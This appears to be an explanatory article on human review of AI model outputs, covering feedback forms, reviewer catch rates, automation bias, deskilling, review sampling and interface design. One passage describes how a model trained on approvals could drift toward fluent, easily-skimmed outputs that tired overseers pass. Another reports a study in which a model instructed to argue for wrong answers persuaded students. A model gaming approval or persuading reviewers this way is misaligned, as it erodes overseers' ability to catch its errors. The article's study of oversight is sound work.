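# Human review of model outputs: feeding corrections back into the model and keeping reviewers able to catch errors

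## How human review of model outputs works and where it can fail

In human review of model outputs, people judge what an AI model produces, before the output takes effect or soon afterwards. For example, a support agent decides whether to send a reply that a model drafted, a moderator looks at a post that a classifier flagged, or a doctor checks a drafted message to a patient. Reviewers keep faulty outputs from reaching anyone and supply judgements that the organisation can use to improve the model.

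The phrase "human in the loop" covers both people whose corrections help train a model and people who check its outputs for errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to aviation, where a person had to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise an action, and to machine learning, where people's responses served as training material. Someone who approves an AI system's work today may be doing all three at once. In medicine, AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", who accepts, rejects or revises what a model has written. This arrangement relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so.

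### One reply, from draft to update

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support agents answered US customers by message and graded a model's suggested replies as they went. To produce each suggestion, one model searches about ten thousand documents, including policies, help articles and past cases, for the 75 most relevant. Another ranks those and keeps the best eight or so, and a language model writes a reply from them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guest asks about the refund for a cancelled booking and the search finds the wrong policy. The draft reply then gives the refund as $400, when the booking qualifies for only $200.

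In many systems, a separate classifier or rule now filters the draft and blocks it, passes it or escalates it to a person. The filter is often a second language model, because people cannot keep up with the volume. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) notes that experts need substantial effort to annotate a few thousand outputs, while a deployed system can produce that many in seconds. *AI-Powered Annotation Pipelines for Stabilizing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which people see only low-confidence outputs, cases where several models contradict one another, potentially harmful inaccuracies and tasks that call for subjective judgement. Under such a scheme, a mistake the model makes with high confidence can go straight to the customer, and no reviewer gives feedback on it.

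In Airbnb's pilot, a customer support agent sees two candidate replies in random order. The agent records which is better and by how much, decides whether to use one and explains why, scores the documents behind the draft for relevance, and names any missing information. Each of the four steps took a median of one to two minutes. A human expert and a language model then check the agent's notes for conflicts with the message the agent sent. For example, an agent might reject a draft for its formatting and then use the same formatting, or quote a refund amount to the guest without recording that the draft's sources lacked it. Automated checks also discarded 14.3% of the examples before the team retrained the search and ranking models, and 34.5% before it retrained the model that writes the replies.

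Engineers use the feedback that survives to make an update, meaning any change to the model or filter. Airbnb retrained its models, scored them on a set of evaluation cases and put them back into service. This cycle had taken three months when annotators worked offline from spreadsheets and logs, and the pilot cut it to weeks. An update can also be as small as a new threshold on the filter. Filters can become outdated too. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a routine for each major version of a recommendation system. Experts label recent outputs, and the team compares those labels with the AI judge's and retrains the judge if its performance has dropped substantially.

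### The forms feedback takes

The agent's easiest option is to mark the $400 reply as acceptable or not. A score, such as two out of five, shows how good or bad the reply is, but neither method shows where the error is. If the agent corrects the reply by replacing $400 with $200, comparing the two versions shows both the mistake and the fix. Corrections take time, though. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Preum warns of doctors "devoting their cognitive energy to playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". Preum and colleagues found that adapting the drafts to each physician's way of communicating could improve accuracy by 33% and reduce editing by 26%.

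A preference records which of two outputs is better. Reviewers can give one quickly, but it is easy to read too much into it, since the better of two replies may still contain the wrong refund. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained only on replies that agents clearly preferred. A helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the sources the model cited and those people cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. The agents' decisions to adopt replies carried information that their preferences lacked. When the training data included only preferred replies that agents had also adopted, the citation overlap rose to 0.137, and helpfulness was 0.718, still above the starting point.

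The remaining form of feedback is a note of missing information, such as "the policy for long stays was not among the documents". Reviewers cannot supply this by choosing between existing drafts. These notes are also hard to write. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, explains that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent, whereas a wrong statement is on the page. At Airbnb, checkers agreed with agents' notes of missing information 76.5% of the time when the agents wrote them during the conversation, and 63.9% of the time when they wrote them afterwards. The delay made almost no difference for the other forms of feedback.

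Some systems infer feedback from reviewers' behaviour instead of asking them questions, counting a sent draft as approved and an unsent one as rejected. But an unsent draft is weak evidence of rejection, because the message may not have needed a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts a model wrote for them. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, however, and 80% of those messages got no response from anyone.

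### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones. The catch rate, or hit rate, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer marks as faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer marks as faulty. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain a fault:

| | Marked faulty | Passed | Total |
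|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound drafts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 70 of the 100 drafts with errors, a catch rate of 70%, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 drafts without errors, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates because this reviewer is right about 925 of the 1,000 drafts, while someone who approved everything unread would be right about 900.

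The catch rate is misleading on its own too, because anyone can raise it by rejecting more. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical illustration in which the same people, with the same skill, catch 50.0% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 78.9% at a rate of 20%. To separate skill from readiness to object, they use an index from signal detection theory:

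d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. At both of Gan and Gan's operating points, d′ is about 1.645.

Catch rates on realistic work can fall well below 70%. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation with 20 primary care physicians. It used 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, says 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which puts the catch rate at roughly 25 to 35%. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reported, although 75% of the group considered the drafts safe. The study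 was small and the patients were fictitious, so the exact rate may not hold in a working clinic.

Physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, but the error survived in a much larger share, so some physicians must have edited a draft and left the mistake in it. Those edits look like corrections in the log, which matters for anyone who wants to train on such data.

### Four problems behind a missed error

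An agent who lets the $400 refund through may have done so for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Automation bias means following an automated aid when it is wrong, or missing what it fails to flag. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses the standard names for these, errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the agent would have written $200 without the draft but defers to it. In an error of omission, the agent does not look because no warning appears. The agent still has the skill in both cases. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that a related problem, poor monitoring of an automated task, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Gan and Gan, summarising this literature, report that experts also show automation bias, and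 that training and instructions have not prevented it.

A reviewer can lose track of the facts of a case, which human-factors researchers call a loss of situation awareness. For example, an agent who takes over after the model has exchanged a dozen messages with a guest may know the refund policy perfectly but not know that the guest changed the dates last week. Giving the agent time to read the history, or a good summary of it, will fix this, while more practice with refunds will not.

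Deskilling is a reviewer's lasting loss of an ability after a period of doing the task with automation. The agent could once work out the refund from the policy and now cannot, even with the draft hidden and the history available. *AI as Teammate* (2026) connects this to automation bias and argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, but the skill erodes as these acts accumulate. How often this happens at work is less certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one contested observational study in medicine, a precedent from aviation (where thinking skills suffered more than manual ones) and a set of small or correlational findings.

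Some agents never acquired the skill because they joined after the model arrived and have only ever edited drafts. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) call this "never-skilling" in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. These agents need teaching from the start, not a refresher course. Greengrass argues that never-skilling can also affect experienced people, wherever they rely on the AI to make sense of an unfamiliar kind of case. For example, a support agent with ten years' experience may never have handled by hand a policy introduced last spring. Abdulnour and colleagues also describe "mis-skilling", in which people learn the model's errors as correct practice. This may be the worst outcome for feedback, because such a reviewer will confidently change a correct $200 to an incorrect $400.

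Testing reviewers on fresh cases without the model's help helps distinguish those who defer to the model from those who lack the skill to catch its errors. A reviewer who catches refund errors on this test but misses them when shown the model's draft is probably deferring to the draft. A reviewer who misses them in both settings lacks the skill, and only earlier records can show whether that reviewer ever had it.

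### Where the ideas come from

Most of these distinctions are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, along with the job of watching the automation.

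People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the automation is even harder. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have that feel. Manual skills and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both decay without use, yet operators are likely to need more skill than usual when something goes wrong. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The "final irony" in the paper is that the most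 successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge's arguments don't fit AI review perfectly, because a support agent makes a separate decision about every reply, which is a more active job than watching a dial. But one of them applies almost unchanged. An organisation installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), written forty years later, concludes that the original warnings are still relevant and adds others, including that it is hard to see where an AI system's limits are.

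Using human judgements as training data has a separate and shorter history. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trace the later work from 2020, when researchers applied human feedback to summarisation. In 2022 OpenAI used comparisons between outputs to train models to follow instructions, and Anthropic began to collect judgements continuously as its models changed. That year Anthropic also introduced a method in which a model, guided by written principles, supplies much of the feedback in place of people.

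### How weaker reviewers and better models affect each other

A reviewer of model outputs is both a safeguard, like Bainbridge's operator, and a source of data, like the people in the 2017 experiments. When the reviewer becomes less careful, more errors get through and the model learns from worse feedback. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop between these two problems. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation is fluent, when an alert one would scrutinise it and might withhold approval. If training treats both overseers' approvals as evidence of success, the model drifts towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely the next time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system measures approval and a plan can be approved without being correct. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is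 more about the individual steps than the whole loop.

The model also affects its reviewers. As an automated aid improves, an organisation has less reason to pay for human practice. In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff with the weakest automated checker catch 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest checker, the organisation drops routine practice altogether, and staff catch 99.3% of errors while the checker works but 21.5% when it first fails. The simulation uses assumed costs, and no one has measured these catch rates in a workplace. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that people who supervise a machine's output may also never learn whether it beats their own judgement, which leaves them unsure when to overrule it.

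A better model can make the feedback less accurate even before the reviewer's skill declines. Suppose an update to the model in the table cuts faulty drafts from 100 in 1,000 to 20, while the reviewer still catches 70% of faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. The reviewer now rejects 14 faulty drafts and 49 sound ones. The share of rejections that are correct falls from 61% to 22%, so a team that retrains on them unchecked will mostly teach the model to avoid sound drafts. If the reviewer then gets less practice at spotting faults and the catch rate drops to 50%, only 10 of 59 rejections are correct, and half of the 20 faulty drafts enter the training data as approved work.

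Routine figures would not necessarily show any of this. Airbnb reported that its pilot brought higher agreement between agents and checkers, more helpful replies and a 4.5% rise in the rate at which agents adopted the drafts. Zhao and colleagues list annotation fatigue and the study's short duration as limitations, and they leave the effect on agents' own skills to future work.

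## Choosing which outputs people review

People can review every output when there are few of them or when each one matters greatly, as with a drafted message to a patient, but a larger service has to choose which ones to review. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs a day. At a minute each, reviewing them all would take 1,667 hours, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. A team with time for 2,000 reviews might use them to stop harmful outputs, find training examples for the model, or measure how often the filter is wrong. Outputs chosen for one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

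### Flagged, high-stakes and disputed outputs

Reviewers usually start with whatever a filter flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known harmful files scan users' content and behaviour, and trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation in context. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. They escalate a limited subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, for in-depth investigation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports as a separate way for cases to reach review.

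Checking flagged outputs is a good use of reviewers' time because harmful outputs are much more common among them than among the rest. Suppose the filter flags 1,000 of the day's 100,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 400 of those are harmful and stop them. The team can then use the 600 false alarms to make the filter more precise.

If reviewers can't handle every flag, the team can put those with the highest stakes first. Meta said in 2024 that it ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break its rules. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of those posts were mild or plainly harmless, and the decisions often did little to improve Meta's filters. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which summarises published descriptions of the queue, reports that the ranking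 also depends on how long a review will take.

Complaints can reveal errors that the filter missed, but only errors that people notice and mind. A guest will probably write in if the model offers $200 too little, but has little reason to if it offers $200 too much. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that some users don't report harmful content because they went looking for it. At Pinterest, where they work, the measured rate of rule-breaking content correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Because some customers also complain more than others, the email-security team in *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) has one member label 10 to 50 randomly chosen flagged emails each working day to estimate what share of flags are correct,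 regardless of who complains.

Appeals have the opposite limitation, because they reveal wrongful blocks but not missed violations. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% in the previous half-year, when Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. The rise could mean that more bans were mistaken, or only that more of the wrongly banned users appealed. Neither percentage is the error rate for bans, since most banned users never appealed.

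### Outputs the model is least sure of

Active learning means choosing the cases a model should learn most from and asking people to label them. In one common form, uncertainty sampling, reviewers get the outputs that score closest to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly safe) to 1 (certainly harmful).

OpenAI used this method when it built an early moderation filter. Harmful text was so rare in its traffic that random samples contained little to learn from, and only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes three streams of text for labelling: random samples, text that scored above a threshold, and text that scored near 0.5. To test the mixture, the team trained one filter on it and another on random samples alone. Both started from 6,000 public examples, and in each of three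 rounds the team added about 2,000 samples from a pool of 500,000. About 40% of the samples from the mixture were harmful, against 3.4% of the random ones, and the filter trained on the mixture improved more in every category. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the uncertain texts from that of the high-scoring ones, so it is better evidence for choosing text that is likely to be harmful than for uncertainty sampling in particular.

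The advantage may disappear where useful examples are common. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection gave little or no benefit over random sampling when training language models on preferences between replies. The paper attributes this to the variety of replies to choose from and to how much the models had already learned. Another likely reason is that almost any pair of replies yields a preference, whereas about 97% of the random texts in OpenAI's experiment contained nothing harmful. The paper tested one selection method on two datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people in language technology, found the same obstacles to active learning as a survey more than 15 years earlier: complicated set-up, uncertain savings and inadequate tools.

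Reviewing the least confident outputs first can also help when the corrections won't be used for training. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model judged which medication changes counted as a new line of treatment for 136 patients, and clinicians corrected its judgments. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, the clinicians had to review 112 patients in random order, 84 if they started with the model's least confident judgments, or 63 if they used the paper's own selection method.

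Reviewing the outputs with the lowest confidence can miss errors made with high confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore uses confidence only to sort outputs into groups for auditing, not as the probability that an output is correct.

When people review the outputs a model is least confident about, they can also check a random sample of the rest, which can reveal errors the model made confidently if the sample is large enough. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed the 40 items on which a model was least confident and agreed with it on 35. They then checked 24 random items from the rest and agreed with it on all of them. The paper presents this as evidence that its labels are about as accurate as fully manual ones, but finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with an error rate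 of up to 14%.

### The selective-labels problem

A team that reviews only flagged outputs can measure the filter's false alarms but not its misses. Suppose the filter misses about 200 harmful outputs a day, and 40% of its flags are correct. The team retrains it on the reviewers' verdicts, and the new version flags 500 outputs, of which 390, or 78%, are harmful. But the filter now misses about 210 harmful outputs a day, and the team can't see the increase because no one has labelled the missed outputs.

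Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so outcomes are known only for people whom judges chose to release. A model can therefore be accurate for those people but wrong about the defendants who were held. The paper's remedy, called contraction, relies on lenient judges, who release some defendants whom stricter judges would hold. Those defendants' outcomes make it possible to compare a model with the stricter judges.

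Statistical corrections usually need every case to have some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says this rarely holds, because the cases that people find easiest to rule out never enter the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if every kind of case has a chance of being labeled and the recorded information accounts for which cases were. If a judge acts on something that isn't in the file, the second condition fails and the method can give only a range. If reviewers see only flagged outputs, the first condition fails for the 99,000 unflagged outputs.

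This is easier to fix for model outputs than for bail. No court would release defendants at random to see what happens, but reviewers can read a random sample of the outputs that the filter passed, at about a minute each. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies the idea to fraud detection. Analysts audit randomly selected cases, and software takes over the cases in a range of risk scores only when enough audit results support it. Facebook (2019) gave a similar reason for measuring how much harmful content people see, noting that the main cause is sometimes content that no one detected or reported.

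### Estimating what the filter missed

To estimate how many harmful outputs the filter missed, the team reviews a random 1,000 of the 99,000 outputs it passed and finds 2 harmful ones. Each reviewed output represents 99, so the filter missed an estimated 2 × 99 = 198 harmful outputs. It therefore caught 400 of about 598, or about 67%.

This estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only two harmful outputs. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 1,000 runs from 0.024% to 0.72%, or 24 to 713 missed outputs a day, so the filter's catch rate could be between 36% and 94%. A larger sample narrows the interval. If the team repeats the exercise for ten days and finds 20 harmful outputs in 10,000, the estimate is still 198 a day, but the interval shrinks to between 121 and 306.

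With the same 10,000 reviews, the team can narrow it further by looking harder where misses are likely. Say that 9,000 of each day's unflagged outputs score just below the filter's threshold, and the other 90,000 score much lower. The team reviews 500 from each group every day, which is a stratified sample. A near-miss then has a 1 in 18 chance of selection, and a low-scoring output has a 1 in 180 chance. To correct for this imbalance, the team gives each harmful output it finds a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, and adds up the weights:

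estimated misses = Σ (1 ÷ chance of selection)

If reviewers find 100 harmful near-misses and 1 harmful low-scoring output in ten days, the estimate is 100 × 18 + 1 × 180 = 1,980 misses, or 198 a day. Without the weights, the estimate from 101 finds in 10,000 reviews would be about 1,000 a day, five times too high.

| Reviews of unflagged outputs | Harmful outputs found | Estimated misses a day | 95% interval | Filter's catch rate |
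|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 2 | 198 | 24 to 713 | 36% to 94% |
| 10,000 at random | 20 | 198 | 121 to 306 | 57% to 77% |
| 10,000, half near-misses and half low-scoring | 100 and 1 | 198 | about 160 to 290 | 58% to 71% |

Most of the uncertainty in the last row comes from the low-scoring group, where finding one harmful output counts as much as finding ten near-misses. A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate even when it is stratified. If reviewers check 500 low-scoring outputs on the first day and find nothing harmful, that group could still contain as many as 660 harmful outputs.

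Pinterest has drawn a weighted sample of this kind every day for more than a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Dobi and colleagues report that the samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as same-size samples weighted by views alone. A language model labels the items, and people check a random subset. When an unexpected change triggers an alert, people also check the violations that most affect the estimate.

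In the team's simulations, weighting by risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself. Making the risk score much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but didn't push the estimate consistently too high or too low, and on average it stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

Other tests also found gains from stratifying, with exceptions. Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, checked a classifier that picks out paragraphs about wages, which were rare in their records. In a simulation, they compared sampling 600 paragraphs at random with sampling 60 from each of ten score bands. Sampling by band reduced the variance of the estimated catch rate from 0.034 to 0.014.

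*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides outputs into groups and samples by score within each group. On an image classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one-ninth the mean squared error of 100 random labels. But on another dataset, sampling by score without the groups worked better.

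A weighted sample can be used for both training and measurement. In *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025), each batch of human labels improves the model and contributes to an unbiased estimate of the total. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) recommends a separate monitoring set with the same share of rare cases as production, because the known-answer items that give reviewers feedback may work better when they include a higher share of rare cases.

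All these estimates also depend on the reviewers being right. The reviewer in the earlier table, who catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, would mark about 51 of the 1,000 random outputs as harmful. The team would then estimate more than 5,000 misses a day instead of 198. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for this:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

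Here that is (0.0513 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.002, the correct 2 in 1,000. But if the team believed the false-alarm rate was 4.9% instead of 5%, the formula would give 3.5 in 1,000. For harm this rare, a second review of every output marked harmful is a safer way to remove false alarms, although it won't recover the harmful outputs that the first reviewer missed.

Changes in how reviewers work can also look like changes in the outputs. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples.

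## Deciding what reviewers see before they judge

Reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same output, depending on what they see first and how much work it takes to reject it. For the support agent with the $400 refund, someone has to decide whether the agent works out the refund before seeing the draft, whether rejecting the draft means rewriting it, what else appears beside it, and how many drafts arrive in an hour. The agent's verdicts also depend on how often the drafts are wrong, which nobody can freely choose.

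### Judging before or after the model's verdict

Showing the model's verdict straight away is the quickest arrangement, and it helps when the verdict is right. But reviewers may also agree with a wrong verdict.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

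| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the study did not measure how well they would have done alone, and the figures in the first column probably reflect some help from correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures may not hold for a working product.

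*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers each read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Because the inexperienced readers did better on the same scans without the marks, their extra mistakes came from relying on the AI during the reading. Neither experiment can show a lasting loss of skill, which would require testing readers without AI before and after a period of working with it.

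Hiring decisions show the same pattern. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but followed severely biased AI picks about 90% of the time.

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the model's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think a case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. One condition had no AI. In two others, participants immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, and one of these also displayed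 the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. In the three forcing conditions, participants either made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

The forcing steps reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The comparison with immediate suggestions pools all three forcing steps, so it is better evidence for adding some forcing step than for having people decide first.

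Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

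An AI's output can also influence reviewers who see it only after making their first judgment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who rated mammograms, then saw an AI's output and could change their answers. Some changed a rating because the output showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Seeing the output second can therefore help reviewers find real oversights, but it can also reassure those who haven't looked again.

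A model can also talk people out of an answer they have already given. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation they answered again and saw which answer was correct. For 37 students, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth it disagreed with their original answer, and they switched to its answer 61% of the time. Students whose model had been right all four times switched 95% of the time.

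Not all of the 61% who switched were following a wrong answer, because the model was right for about half of the students in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues had also picked a question that each student was individually unsure about. They estimated a student's chance of switching at random as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence from 0 to 1, and this averaged about 40%. The students did learn from the feedback. Over the first four conversations, the share who gave in when this model disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35%.

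Many reviewers never get such prompt feedback. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people without feedback followed a consistently unhelpful model 48% of the time and a helpful one 38%. People with feedback followed the unhelpful model 21% of the time and the helpful one 67%. The 21% is far below the 61% in the first experiment, probably because a later experiment ended with questions people felt sure about. Everyone answered before hearing from the model, so the study can't show whether answering first gave any protection, but it wasn't enough to prevent persuasion.

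Judging first also takes longer, because reviewers do the task themselves before seeing the model's output. If the task is to write a long reply, the model's draft no longer saves them that work. A support agent could instead enter just the refund amount before the draft appears. The draft could not have influenced that decision, which makes it valuable for training even if the agent changes it later. When people see the model's answer before giving a verdict, the answer influences the verdict, so a model trained on these verdicts is partly learning from its own answers. If judging first is too slow to use everywhere, reviewers can do it on a random sample of cases.

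### Rejecting an output or correcting it

A correction is more useful for training than a bare rejection, but requiring one makes rejecting an output more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how this affects reviewers' verdicts. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Participants saw a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the values themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants also had to type the right value whenever they rejected one. Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four had a wrong value and three a correct one.

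Participants who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. They were still slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, because the drop in wrongly rejected suggestions outweighed the extra misses. In a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but those who had to type corrections still wrongly rejected fewer suggestions. The requirement probably did little to improve accuracy and mainly made people more inclined to accept suggestions.

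One table may account for much of the fall in wrongful rejections. The value suggested for it was correct, but participants had to know two ways to measure emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% got it right. Having to supply a better number may have stopped some people from rejecting a value they didn't understand.

A reviewer's accuracy can rise even as more faulty drafts get through. The reviewer in the earlier table catches 70 of 100 faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 45 of 900 sound ones. If this reviewer had to rewrite every rejected draft, they might become more reluctant to reject, catching only 60 faulty drafts and wrongly rejecting 24 sound ones. Accuracy would rise from 92.5% to 93.6% and d′ would hardly change, but ten more customers would get a faulty reply. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false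 alarm.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct those the first group flags. Accepting an output then takes the first group the same effort as rejecting it. The drawback is that a second person has to read each flagged case, although that person may also notice some of the false alarms.

Other changes to the task made less difference. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, perhaps because it was too small or because participants were already trying hard. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had taken a survey a week earlier, those with a less favourable view missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

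Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. For those errors, training in the rules seems more promising than a better-designed screen. Nobody checked the tables without suggestions, so the experiment can't measure how much the suggestions misled people. It also can't measure lasting skill loss, because it consisted of a single task of ten tables.

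### Showing uncertainty and explanations

A model can mark the parts of an output where its uncertainty is highest, so that reviewers know where to look. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images from self-driving research, where a model draws a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian and people adjust the boxes. The model can identify a cyclist with high confidence and still misplace the edges of the box, so half of the interfaces in the study coloured each edge on a scale from blue, for low uncertainty about its position, to red, for high uncertainty.

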